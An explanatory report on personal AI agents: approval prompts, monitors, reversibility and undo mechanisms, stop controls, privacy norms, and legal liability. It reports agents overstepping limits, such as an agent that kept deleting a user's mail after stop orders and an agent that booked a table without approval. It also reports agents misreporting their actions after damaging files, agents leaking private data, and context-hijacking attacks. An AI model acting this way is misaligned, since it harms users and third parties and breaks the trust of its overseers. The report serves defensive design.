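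The prompt shows the user's original words at the top, then the file's history and the exact action. Just above the buttons is a statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. The prompt doesn't label this a violation, so the user still has to judge whether it is one. If the action's details change after approval, the system checks again.

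Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 per kind. Each volunteer judged 12 proposed actions, six of which broke the user's restriction.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
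| Those details, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The log and the consequence-based prompt contain the same facts, so the difference between them measures the effect of organising those facts. After statistical adjustment, the consequence-based prompt led to 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the log, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so organising the facts may have had no effect on unsafe approvals. People decided faster with the consequence-based prompt than with the log, but took about twice as long as with the short description.

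The prompt seemed no better than the log at helping participants catch violations that depended on a chain of steps. They approved seven out of 30 such violations with each. A one-sentence prompt may be too short to explain how data passed through three or four files.

Everyday use would also differ from the experiment. Half of the proposed actions were unsafe, so participants had good reason to stay alert. Someone whose agent misbehaves once a month would probably read less carefully. The prompt also needs a restriction to display, and Robb never told Muse to keep his address private, because he assumed it would ask. His "always allow" would have prevented any prompt from appearing. A statement such as "this gives a stranger your home address" could still have helped if the system had required fresh approval before sharing it.

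The monitor behind the prompt can also block actions without asking anyone. In a separate test with two small language models, blocking both violations and unknown cases reduced successful attacks from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent, and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. When the researchers stopped the monitor from comparing actions with the user's own restriction, it caught only 37.5% of the violations that built up over several actions, down from 86.2%, and raised three times as many false alarms.

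These results assume a complete record of what the agent did. When parts of the record were missing, the monitor caught 63.8% of such violations, and with unknown cases blocked, the agent could finish only 76.7% of its legitimate work. This is a serious problem for personal agents because they connect to services run by many different companies. If a service turns a private letter into a summary without reporting which letter it used, the monitor can't show the user what the agent is about to send.

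## Reversibility: drafts, undo, recovery and stopping

No monitor or prompt catches every mistake, so it also matters whether the user can undo one. If an agent moves a file to the wrong folder, the user can move it back. If it books the wrong week at the dentist, the user can cancel, perhaps for a fee. But if it tells the practice about the anxiety medication, the user can't take that information back.

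*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions into five classes and suggests how freely an agent should take each. The examples here are not from the paper.

| Class | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Looking up free hours | Act |
| Restorable | Moving a private file | Act, then tell the user |
| Compensable | Booking with free cancellation | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
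| Hard to recover | Deleting mail that only an administrator can restore | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Disclosing an address | Never act alone |

An action is restorable only if there is a full record of the earlier state, the agent or its user can put that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. Adding an entry to a private calendar meets all three conditions, but adding one to a shared calendar no longer meets the third once a colleague has read the entry.

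Restorable actions can still do serious harm. If an agent deletes the calendar entry for an operation that morning and the user misses the operation, restoring the entry the next day does not undo the harm. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes approval rules that consider an action's impact as well as its reversibility.

### How the class changes

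If an agent moves an insurer's email to Gmail's trash, the user can recover it for 30 days, according to Google's *Delete or recover Gmail messages*. In a work account, an administrator can then restore it for another 25 days, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*.

| Time since deletion | Who can restore the email | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | The user | Restorable |
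| 30 to 55 days | An administrator, in a work account | Hard to recover |
| More than 55 days | Nobody | Irreversible |

A personal account has no administrator, so the email cannot be recovered after 30 days. An agent can also skip the trash. Google's *Method*, a reference page for programmers, describes an operation that deletes a message immediately and permanently, and advises using the trash instead. The operation requires full access to the mailbox, so an agent with narrower permission could not use it.

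A recovery period helps only if the user notices the mistake in time. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tidies a folder as asked but silently overwrites files its user wanted to keep. The user might not look for those files until tax season.

Whether an action can be undone also depends on the software. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved text and then reopened them. In the versions they tested, Chromium and Firefox restored text in a plain box but Safari didn't, and none of the three restored text in a richer editor. A developer therefore can't give "close tab" the same reversibility class for every website and browser.

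Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 tools that agents can use through MCP. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 115 irreversible and 31 restorable. These proportions are rough. When one of them reviewed 148 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings an AI had suggested, only 75 ratings matched the original labels, and 67 marked the tool as harder to undo.

Such a classification lets an agent take restorable actions without asking, but it did not reduce the number of approval requests in Waghmare and Sufi's test. When they replayed 1,209 recorded runs that involved no attack, their system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that asks before every change. To ask less often, designers need to make more of the actions reversible.

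### Archiving or deleting 1,000 emails

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear 1,000 old emails from the inbox. The expected loss is

L = N × e × u × h

where N is the number of emails, e is the agent's error rate, u is the share of mistakes that nobody can put right, and h is the average harm from each of those. In the following example, with invented figures, the agent wrongly removes 2% of the emails, and losing one for good costs the user $40.

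| Method | Wrongly removed | Unrecoverable share | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete permanently | 20 | 100% | $800 |
| Move to trash | 20 | 25% | $200 |
| Archive | 20 | 1% | $8 |

The 25% stands for mistakes the user doesn't notice within 30 days. Archived mail leaves the inbox but still appears in searches (Obodda, 2026, *Decide Whether to Delete or Archive in Google Mail*). The remaining 1% allows for cases such as the user forgetting to pay a bill because it is no longer in the inbox.

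To make permanent deletion as safe as archiving, the developer would have to cut the agent's error rate from 2% to 0.02%, or one email in 5,000. Switching to archiving achieves the same reduction in expected loss without improving the model. It also lowers the loss from an unwanted action in Horvitz's formula, so the agent can act on weaker evidence.

The formula leaves out the work of recovery. If finding an archived email takes $1 worth of the user's time, the total for archiving rises to about $28, still far below the other two. The formula also doesn't account for how mistakes cluster. An agent that misreads "old newsletters" as "everything old" makes hundreds of mistakes at once rather than 20 scattered ones, so limiting the size of each batch is worthwhile even when the average loss is small.

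Sometimes the user needs an email permanently deleted. One of Obodda's reasons for deleting an email is that it contains confidential information the recipient should never have received. An archive would keep that information indefinitely, and the trash would keep it for a month. Every backup and snapshot creates the same conflict, because a copy that lets the user undo a deletion also preserves what the user wanted to delete.

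### Holding an action back

A draft keeps an action reversible by postponing it. For example, the agent writes an email to the user's dentist and saves it in the drafts folder, and the user reads it, corrects it and sends it. This works only if the user reads the draft before sending it. A draft can also go out of date, as when the user doesn't open a draft accepting a Tuesday appointment until Wednesday.

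A preview does something similar for actions other than messages. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that services offer agents a "dry run", as some cloud computing services already do for programmers. The agent submits the call as a test, the service works out what would change without changing anything, and the user approves the result before the agent submits the call again. The service has to support this, and the situation may change between the two calls. For example, another customer could take the last cheap seat while the user looks at the preview.

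With delayed sending, the agent passes a finished message to a queue, and ordinary code sends it at a set time unless the user cancels. Email programs with an "undo send" button work this way, usually with a delay of a few seconds. That is long enough for someone who notices a mistake right after pressing "Send", but not for a user who is asleep when the agent writes the message. A personal agent would need to hold non-urgent messages until its user had been awake for a while.

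*Cordon* (2026) builds a more general version of this into the agent's software. Changes to local files take effect provisionally, and the system can roll them back. It holds messages, network requests and other outside effects until it has checked whether the agent has the authority for them and whether what led to them was valid. Once it releases them, it can no longer roll them back.

### Restoring and compensating

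When an action has already taken effect, a snapshot can sometimes reverse it. The software saves the state of a file or database before the agent changes it, and restores the saved copy if something goes wrong. But other people may have made changes in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of restoring a text file after an agent had edited it:

| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole snapshot | Restore only if nothing else has changed | Merge the versions |
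|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else edits the file | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| Someone edits another paragraph | Erases that person's work | Leaves the file for a person to fix | Removes only the agent's edit |
| Someone edits the same line | Erases that person's work | Leaves the file for a person to fix | Leaves the file for a person to fix |

Restoring the whole snapshot always brought back the original file, so a test that checked only for the original would have counted every case as a success. The experiment used small files in a controlled setting and didn't cover edits made during the restoration. Still, the problem would affect any shared shopping list or family calendar.

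Actions in the outside world have no snapshot, so the agent needs compensating actions, such as cancelling a booking. The technique comes from databases, where it dates from 1987 and goes by the name "saga". Suppose a user wants to switch dental practices:

1. The agent books an appointment at the new practice. The compensating action is to cancel it.
2. It adds the appointment to the calendar. The compensating action is to remove the entry.
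3. It cancels the appointment at the old practice. The compensating action is to book again, if the slot is still free.

If a step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. The old appointment is the hardest to get back, so the agent should cancel it last.

Compensation may not reverse every effect of an action. The new practice may keep a deposit, or may already have turned another patient away. Some actions cannot be compensated, so *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires explicit authorisation for them. It also warns that when several agents work at once, undoing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others.

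### GoEX and its successors

GoEX was an early attempt to combine these techniques for agents based on language models. Patil and colleagues argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the action in advance. An agent could therefore act first if the user could undo the action or the possible damage was limited.

When the agent calls a web service, GoEX looks in a table for the call that reverses it. If the table has no entry, a language model writes a reverse call, and GoEX records whether it worked. This record is meant to keep the model from getting the same operation wrong twice, but the first failure could still lose a user's only copy of a document. Developers can avoid this by filling in the table themselves and restricting the agent to operations they know to be reversible.

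GoEX can undo changes to files and databases in two ways. A language model can write the reversal, which GoEX tests on a copy, or GoEX can use established tools that keep earlier versions. The second option is slower but far more dependable. Patil and colleagues suggest saving a local copy of an email before deleting it, so that the deletion can be reversed. They accept that a sent email can't be recalled after a while, and suggest limiting an agent to reading mail if the risk is too great. The paper describes a design and doesn't measure how often its undo works.

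Later systems prepared for failure more systematically. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM writes the compensating actions when it plans a task, and STRATUS, which repairs cloud services, has a separate agent that records completed actions and reverses them. POLAR looks for a sequence of actions that would undo a proposed call, and Waghmare and Sufi report that it rejects calls that aren't reversible enough. But such features remain rare in research. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

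### 290 reports of file misuse

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studies file damage and leaks caused by AI agents. "YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent act without approval prompts. The study draws on 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, mostly about coding agents. Of these, 158 described harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that nobody had shown to cause harm.

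Among the reports of harm and attacks, 44% involved overwriting or otherwise changing files, 39% involved deletion, and 17% involved leaked secrets. Where the reports showed how the agent responded, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and made false statements about what it had done in another 11%.

Where the reports showed whether recovery was possible, 40% of cases were unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair. People probably report disasters more often than mistakes they fix in a minute, so these figures don't show what share of all agent errors are permanent.

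Problems with user review were a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions without review. In 31, including some of the same reports, the approval prompt didn't reveal what the command would do. For example, a prompt might show only the name of a script that deletes files.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that lets the agent work first and the user review the actual changes later:

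1. When the agent runs a command, YoloFS stores any changes in a separate area. The agent sees the changed files, but the originals stay as they were.
2. After the command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted.
3. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach.
4. If a command tries to open a file that needs permission, YoloFS pauses it and asks the user about that particular file. This check has to come first, because no snapshot can undo the reading of a secret.
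5. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and accepts or discards them. The agent can't accept its own changes.

Programmers use Git to keep earlier versions of their files, and GoEX relied on it. But Git covers only selected files in one folder, and an agent can delete the saved versions. YoloFS sits beneath every command the agent runs, so the agent can't bypass it in the same way.

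The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. One command, supposedly for checking code, deleted source files. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, but the original files were intact and the user could have rejected the changes. Without YoloFS, Claude Code avoided the damage in only one task, by asking the user first.

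On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. The average number of questions per task fell from 0.9 to 0.4. YoloFS slowed file reads and writes by no more than 2%, and saving more than 100,000 files at the end of a large programming job took an extra 3.5 seconds.

However, the count of questions leaves out the final review, and a program answered the questions instead of a person. The study therefore doesn't show whether people would have caught the three changes that the agent accepted. The projects in the damage tests also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the harmful changes were easier to spot than they would be among thousands of files.

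YoloFS runs on Linux and protects only files, so it can't hold back a payment or an email. But a mail service could apply the same idea to a mailbox. The agent would mark 1,000 messages for deletion, the service would hide them without deleting them, and the user would review one list, perhaps grouped by sender.

### The instruction that disappeared

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs superintelligence alignment and safety research at Meta (Fortune, 2026), asked her OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting her mail anyway, according to her account, which Willison reproduces.

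Screenshots show her asking at 6:00 PM what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept issuing commands to clear out older messages. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer running the agent.

Yue explained that the same instruction had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the harness replaces older parts of the context with a summary. Her instruction was lost in the process. This explanation is plausible, since Zhong and colleagues found 28 reports of agents losing users' instructions this way. A model that was better at following instructions wouldn't have solved the problem, because the instruction was no longer in its context.

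Yan concludes that an instruction in ordinary language isn't necessarily an enforced limit. Yue's "don't action" was one line of text among thousands, and nothing outside the model checked it. If the agent had only had permission to read mail, it could have lost the same line without deleting anything. A harness that blocked every deletion until the user clicked a button would also have prevented unapproved deletions, however often it summarised the conversation. One of the agent's commands referred to moving messages to the trash, so Yue may have been able to recover some of them, but she doesn't say in her account whether she could.

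### A stop control outside the model

According to Tom's Hardware, readers told Yue that OpenClaw already recognised a plain "stop". Her messages contained other words, so the harness probably passed them to the model as conversation. Within days, OpenClaw (2026) added phrases such as "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to its list of stop commands, but a phrase still works only if the message contains nothing else.

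OpenClaw's *FAQ* now lists 20 English stop phrases, including "stop don't do anything". A longer list helps, but a panicked user who types "please leave my inbox alone" still won't match any of them. By default, such a message only guides the model at its next step. According to the FAQ, users should end background commands by asking the agent to do it, which also depends on the model following the instruction.

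A more dependable design would have a stop button on every device from which the user can give the agent work. It might operate as follows:

1. The button sends a signal straight to the harness, without adding anything to the model's context.
2. The harness refuses all further tool calls, including those from sub-agents.
3. It ends background processes and cancels messages that are waiting to be sent.
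4. It suspends the agent's access to connected accounts until the user restarts it.
5. It shows the user which actions finished, which it cancelled, and which may still be in progress.

Stopping can leave a task half done. If the user stops the agent after it has cancelled the old dental appointment but before it has booked a new one, the user has no appointment. Patil and colleagues suggest letting users require that a task either finish completely or return to its starting point, but that is possible only if every completed step is reversible. Otherwise, the harness has to leave things as they are and tell the user what is missing.

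A stop button also works only if someone is there to press it. An agent that removes five emails a second can remove 900 in the three minutes between Yue's first and last messages, and thousands more if its user is asleep. If the harness limited the agent to 20 removals a minute, the 900 would fall to 60. If the harness also let the agent move emails only to the trash, the user would have 30 days to restore those 60.

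## Other people's consent, and who answers for what the agent does

The user can stop an agent or never install it, but the friends, relatives and colleagues who wrote the messages in the mailbox usually can't do either. In August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages. One person can use it to give ChatGPT access to years of conversations without permission from anyone else in them, Sataua reports in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (2026). The others receive no notice and can't opt out, according to *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on AI systems that imitate a particular person.

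The paper recommends putting consent controls in the messaging platform, which could notify the other party, honour a refusal for one conversation and revoke access later. An AI company would struggle to do this because it has no relationship with the other party. But the controls would bind only agents that go through the platform, so an agent that reads the message database through Full Disk Access would bypass them.

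Agents also write to other people. The buyer who travelled to Robb's home believed he was texting Robb. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply in August 2026, requires providers to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Someone who knows this can at least decide how much to say. People can also question an agent about its owner. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a stranger asked an agent about emails in its owner's mailbox, and the agent disclosed the contents without removing sensitive details.

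Suppose the user's sister has promised to drive the user to the dentist, then emails, "Can't do Tuesday, I have chemotherapy." The agent tells the dentist's office that the user can't come on Tuesday because the user's sister has chemotherapy. The user had allowed the agent to read mail and write to the dentist's office, but the sister had agreed to neither.

### The norms that come with a message

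Contextual integrity, the theory Nissenbaum (2004) introduced in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, explains what is wrong with the agent's message, even though the message is true and goes to a business that handles health information every day. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives an example from medicine, where the norms allow patients to share details of their physical condition but not their salary.

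The theory describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it moves, such as confidentiality. Changing any one of these can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. In the dentist example, the flows might look like this:

| Information | Who it is about | Sender and recipient | Terms | Appropriate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
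| Free hours | User | Agent to booking desk | To arrange a visit | Yes |
| Anxiety medication | User | User to dentist | In confidence, for treatment | Yes |
| Anxiety medication | User | Agent to booking desk | Mentioned only to get a morning slot | Probably not |
| Chemotherapy | Sister | Sister to user | To explain a change of plan | Yes |
| Chemotherapy | Sister | Agent to booking desk | None that the sister agreed to | No |

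A dentist may well need to know about the medication before giving an anaesthetic, so a rule that medication is always secret would be wrong. The theory also doesn't require the agent to ask the sister about everything. Without asking her, the agent can use her email to rule out Tuesday and tell the practice only that Tuesday doesn't work.

Contextual integrity is harder to apply when a setting has no settled norms. People who email a relative generally accept that a spam filter will scan the message. It is much less clear whether they accept that the relative's agent will read it, summarise it and act on it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) reports a dispute over whether to adapt the theory to agents or discard it, partly because one instruction can lead an agent to act across many settings at once. Discarding the theory seems premature, because it gives a clear answer about the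 chemotherapy, even if it leaves open whether the agent should have read the email.

### Choosing the data before the conversation

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to build contextual integrity into an agent. It focuses on an attack it calls context hijacking, in which the other party invents a situation that would justify sharing more data. In one example, a restaurant tells the agent that aliens have invaded and that it needs the user's data to save Earth.

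An ordinary agent holds all the user's data while it talks, so it has to judge each request with the attacker's story in its context. AirGapAgent divides the work between two models:

1. The user states the task before the agent contacts anyone.
2. The first model reads the task and the user's data, and selects what is appropriate to share.
3. The second model talks to the other party and sees only that selection.
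4. If the conversation seems to call for a different context, the agent has to go back to the user.

The first model selects from all the data based on the task, and the second model can disclose only data from that selection. The selection doesn't depend on what the other party asks, so a clever story can't enlarge it.

A single hijacking question reduced the share of private data that an ordinary Gemini Ultra agent protected from 94% to 45%, while AirGapAgent protected 97%. AirGapAgent can still share too much if its first model chooses the wrong data to share, but the attacker can't influence that choice.

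The experiment made the selection easier than it would be in a real mailbox. Each simulated user had a profile of labelled entries, such as a name or a dietary restriction, and the other party asked a single question. All the data was also about the user. In a real mailbox, the sister's chemotherapy would be mentioned in a sentence in an email, and the system would first have to recognise whose information it was.

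### How well current agents keep to the norms

In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested 15 agents on 117 ordinary requests each, with no attacker involved. The agents worked in a simulated workspace with six apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a to-do list. Each request had a list of items the reply should contain and a list of items it should leave out. On average, the agents leaked something in 67.9% of the requests, and 12 of the 15 leaked in more than half.

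In one run, a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to send Nora a status update with the remaining items on a to-do list. The agent sent all 12 items, including entries about the vet, a plumber and the dry-cleaner. In another run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 put confidential personnel information about three employees into an update for a colleague. Those employees weren't part of the conversation and couldn't have corrected the mistake.

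Agents can also achieve a low leakage rate by refusing to work. To correct for this, Goel and Gurevych divide the leakage rate L by the share of requests the agent didn't refuse:

L_engaged = L / (1 − R)

GPT-5.4 leaked information in 18.8% of scenarios but refused 41.9%, so its corrected rate, which counts only the scenarios it didn't refuse, was about 32% (0.188 / 0.581). Claude Opus 4.7 rarely refused and had a corrected rate of 14.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 98.3%. Gemini also included the required items most often, so an agent that does its tasks well may still leak information.

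Later models still leaked information. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model and agent software on 936 tasks. Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code leaked in 32.5% of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 94.4%. The same Claude model leaked in 43.6% when it ran in OpenClaw, so the surrounding software matters too. Repeating each task five times raised the share of tasks with at least one leak by 4 to 19 percentage points, and an agent that sends an update every week would have many chances to leak.

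The agents leaked credit-card information in 17.1% of cases, but booking details in 76.5% and personal preferences in 84.7%. This suggests that they recognise sensitive types of data more readily than inappropriate flows of information. *Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models* (2025) stresses that contextual integrity concerns how information flows and doesn't treat particular types of data as inherently private.

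Neither benchmark measures how often agents leak information in daily use, because Goel and Gurevych searched for scenarios likely to cause leaks, and Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked. Language models also helped decide what counted as inappropriate, though people who checked their judgments largely agreed. The comparisons between agents are more reliable than the absolute leak rates.

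When Goel and Gurevych told three agents to name the recipient and the applicable norms before writing a reply, average corrected leakage fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the share of replies with all the required items rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. A separate AI filter also reduced leaks, but it had no information about the task and removed so much that only 22.5% of replies remained complete. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) extends the first approach by making the agent label each planned information flow with the five elements of contextual integrity and consider the consequences for the people involved before it acts.

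### What European law gives the people in the mailbox

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent in Article 4 as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes". The data subject is the person the information is about, so the user can't consent for the sister.

Article 6 also allows a company to process personal data without consent for a legitimate interest, provided that the other person's interests don't outweigh it. But Article 9 generally prohibits processing health data, and a legitimate interest isn't one of its exceptions. A provider would need some other justification for letting its agent interpret the sister's email, and it isn't obvious which one fits.

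The problem is older than agents. *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025) describes Alice and Bob, who both let their email provider analyse their mail. When Alice writes to Bob about Carol, the provider learns a good deal about Carol, who never consented. Europe's data protection supervisor recommended a rule that one person's consent must not harm the rights of others mentioned in a message. The recommendation concerned a 2017 proposal that the Commission decided to withdraw in 2025, so the rule never became law.

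The user may fall outside the GDPR. Article 2 exempts "purely personal or household" activities, which would normally include booking one's own dentist appointment. But in its 2003 *Lindqvist* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice refused to apply the exemption to a woman who had described fellow parish volunteers on a public website. A user whose agent posts publicly about friends could lose the exemption too.

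Under recital 18 of the GDPR, the exemption doesn't cover companies that provide the means for household processing. The sister could therefore complain about the provider of a hosted agent even if she had no valid complaint against her sibling. If the user runs both OpenClaw and the language model at home, there may be no company for her to complain about.

Several other duties affect the design directly:

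- **Withdrawal:** Under Article 7, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. A provider that relies on consent shouldn't offer one button to connect a mailbox and require a letter to disconnect it. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful.
- **Design and defaults:** Article 25 requires companies to build data protection into their systems and, by default, to process only what each purpose needs. This applies to how much they collect, how long they keep it and who can reach it.
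- **Erasure:** Article 17 lets people have their data deleted when, for example, the company no longer needs it or never had a lawful reason to process it. There are exceptions, such as for legal claims. Under Article 19, the company must also tell those it sent the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

The sister has these erasure rights too, but she may not know the agent has her data. The provider could also have trouble finding it if the memory says only "sister has chemo". Navaie's *Agentic AI's Hidden Data Trail* suggests labelling every log, plan and cached file with the number of the task that produced it, so that one command can delete them all. That would remove the sister's details along with the rest of the dentist task. Navaie also proposes that agents use the least intrusive data source that will do. If a home system can detect with a motion sensor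 that someone is in, it shouldn't use a camera.

Regulators have mostly applied existing duties to agents. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office said in a January 2026 report that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of agents they develop or deploy. The following month, the Dutch data protection authority warned against using OpenClaw and similar agents on systems that hold sensitive data. Britain's competition regulator told businesses in March that they answer for an AI agent's dealings with customers as they would for an employee's. These statements make it harder for a company to blame its software, but they give less guidance on an agent that belongs to the customer.

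### Contracts that no person read

In ordinary law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else and can bind them to a contract. Software isn't a person, but it can have a similar effect under US law. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". If the user's agent accepts a $50 cancellation fee from the practice's booking system, the user may owe the fee without having seen it.

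Under the E-SIGN Act, a federal law from 2000, a contract is not invalid merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The official comments on the 1999 act treat an electronic agent as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. But the drafters foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously, and they left courts room to respond.

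Section 10 lets people cancel some transactions they made by mistake, and a contract can't remove this right. Suppose someone accidentally books two check-ups on the practice's automated booking page, which offers no chance to correct the error. They can cancel if they promptly report the error and return anything they received, and if they haven't benefited from it.

This probably doesn't help when the user's own agent orders two check-ups, because the section covers an error "made by the individual" in dealing with someone else's electronic agent. The user made no error, except perhaps in trusting the agent. If the booking page showed a confirmation step, only the agent saw it, and the law doesn't specify whether that counts as a chance to correct the mistake. Otherwise, the user would have to rely on the general law of mistake, which is less predictable.

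### Who pays?

Investor Jason Yeh asked Instinct, a personal agent, to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, and he had to pay a $200 cancellation fee he had never approved, according to Vogel (2026), in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*

The restaurant kept a table free for what looked like a normal booking. Yeh gave the agent access but asked only for information. Instinct's developer could have prevented the booking most easily, for example by blocking reservations when the user has asked for a search. That is a good reason to make providers pay for such errors. The argument is weaker when a user has knowingly given an agent broad permission, since the provider would then be insuring the user against their own choice. A provider facing liability might also ask for approval so often that users stop reading the requests.

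Existing law divides the question among several rules, and none settles it:

- California now bars companies from avoiding civil liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously. A claimant still has to establish that the company was otherwise liable.
- US law limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. This doesn't cover use by a person with actual, implied or apparent authority, and it is unclear how that test applies to software that the user gave the card to.
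- The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They cover injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but a purely financial loss like Yeh's or a breach of privacy isn't enough by itself.

Terms of service can shift some of the loss back to users, subject to consumer law. Vogel, who heads the non-profit EqualAI, argues that companies should decide before launch who investigates an unauthorised action and how they will compensate the user. She also cites a public record of 59 agent incidents since July 2025, which took a median of 70 days to come to light. By then, the parties may disagree about what the user asked for, and a chat log held by the provider isn't neutral evidence.

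### What a signed mandate proves

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025 with more than 60 other organisations, is meant to supply better evidence of what a user authorised. It records each authorisation in digitally signed documents called mandates.

To sign a mandate m, the user's device combines it with a secret key k and produces a signature s = Sign(k, m). Anyone with the matching public key p can run a check, Verify(p, m, s). If someone changes "$50" to "$500" in m, the check fails. The first version of AP2 had three kinds of mandate:

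| Mandate | When it comes into use | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Cart | The merchant signs an offer, and the user then signs while present | The exact purchase, price, payee and refund terms |
| Intent | The user signs before leaving the agent to shop alone | The agent's restatement of the request, limits on the purchase and an expiry time |
| Payment | It accompanies the payment to the card network and bank | That an agent took part, and whether the user was present |

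Suppose the dental practice wants a $50 deposit. If the user is present, the practice signs an offer for Tuesday at ten, and the user confirms it with a fingerprint on their phone. If the practice later charges $80, the signed offer shows that the user agreed to $50. If the user will be asleep, they can sign an intent beforehand to pay up to $50 for a check-up next week, with a refundable deposit. Ordinary code can then check the price, the date and the refund terms before the payment goes through.

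The signature on a mandate shows that someone signed the text with the user's key and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the user read the text, or even that the user was the person holding the unlocked phone. People can sign a mandate as carelessly as they click "Allow" on any other approval prompt.

With an Intent Mandate, the user also signs the agent's version of the request. If they asked for "my usual dentist" and the agent wrote "a dental practice", a booking with any practice would satisfy the mandate. The mandate would then be valid evidence of a purchase the user didn't want. The mandate covers only the purchase, so it wouldn't show that the agent had told the practice about the sister.

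If the user's phone holds the signing key and requires a fingerprint for each signature, the provider can't produce a signature alone. If the key is on the same cloud computer as the agent, an agent that makes a mistake or is hijacked might sign for the user, and the mandate would prove very little.

Mandates narrow a dispute over a charge, but they don't decide who bears the loss. If the charge exceeds the signed limit, someone other than the user probably made the mistake. If it is within the limit but isn't what the user wanted, the dispute is about how the agent understood the request, which the signature can't resolve.

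### A user's permission without the site's

A user's signature also can't show that a website accepts agents. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser with an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised the assistant as a human customer, and Perplexity called the suit an attempt to suppress a competing product.

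Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. A 2016 precedent helped its case, because the Ninth Circuit appeals court had held that a website could revoke a company's access even though users had given that company their passwords. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued.

The Ninth Circuit cancelled that order on 4 August. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the decision depended on who "accessed" Amazon's computers. The Comet browser runs on the customer's machine and requests pages from Amazon. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about where to click. The judges concluded that the assistant is a tool and that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon. The claim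 under California's similar law failed for the same reason.

This preliminary ruling was the first by a federal appeals court on AI agents and the anti-hacking law, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The court held that Amazon was unlikely to win on these claims and sent the case back to the district court. On 10 September it left the ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

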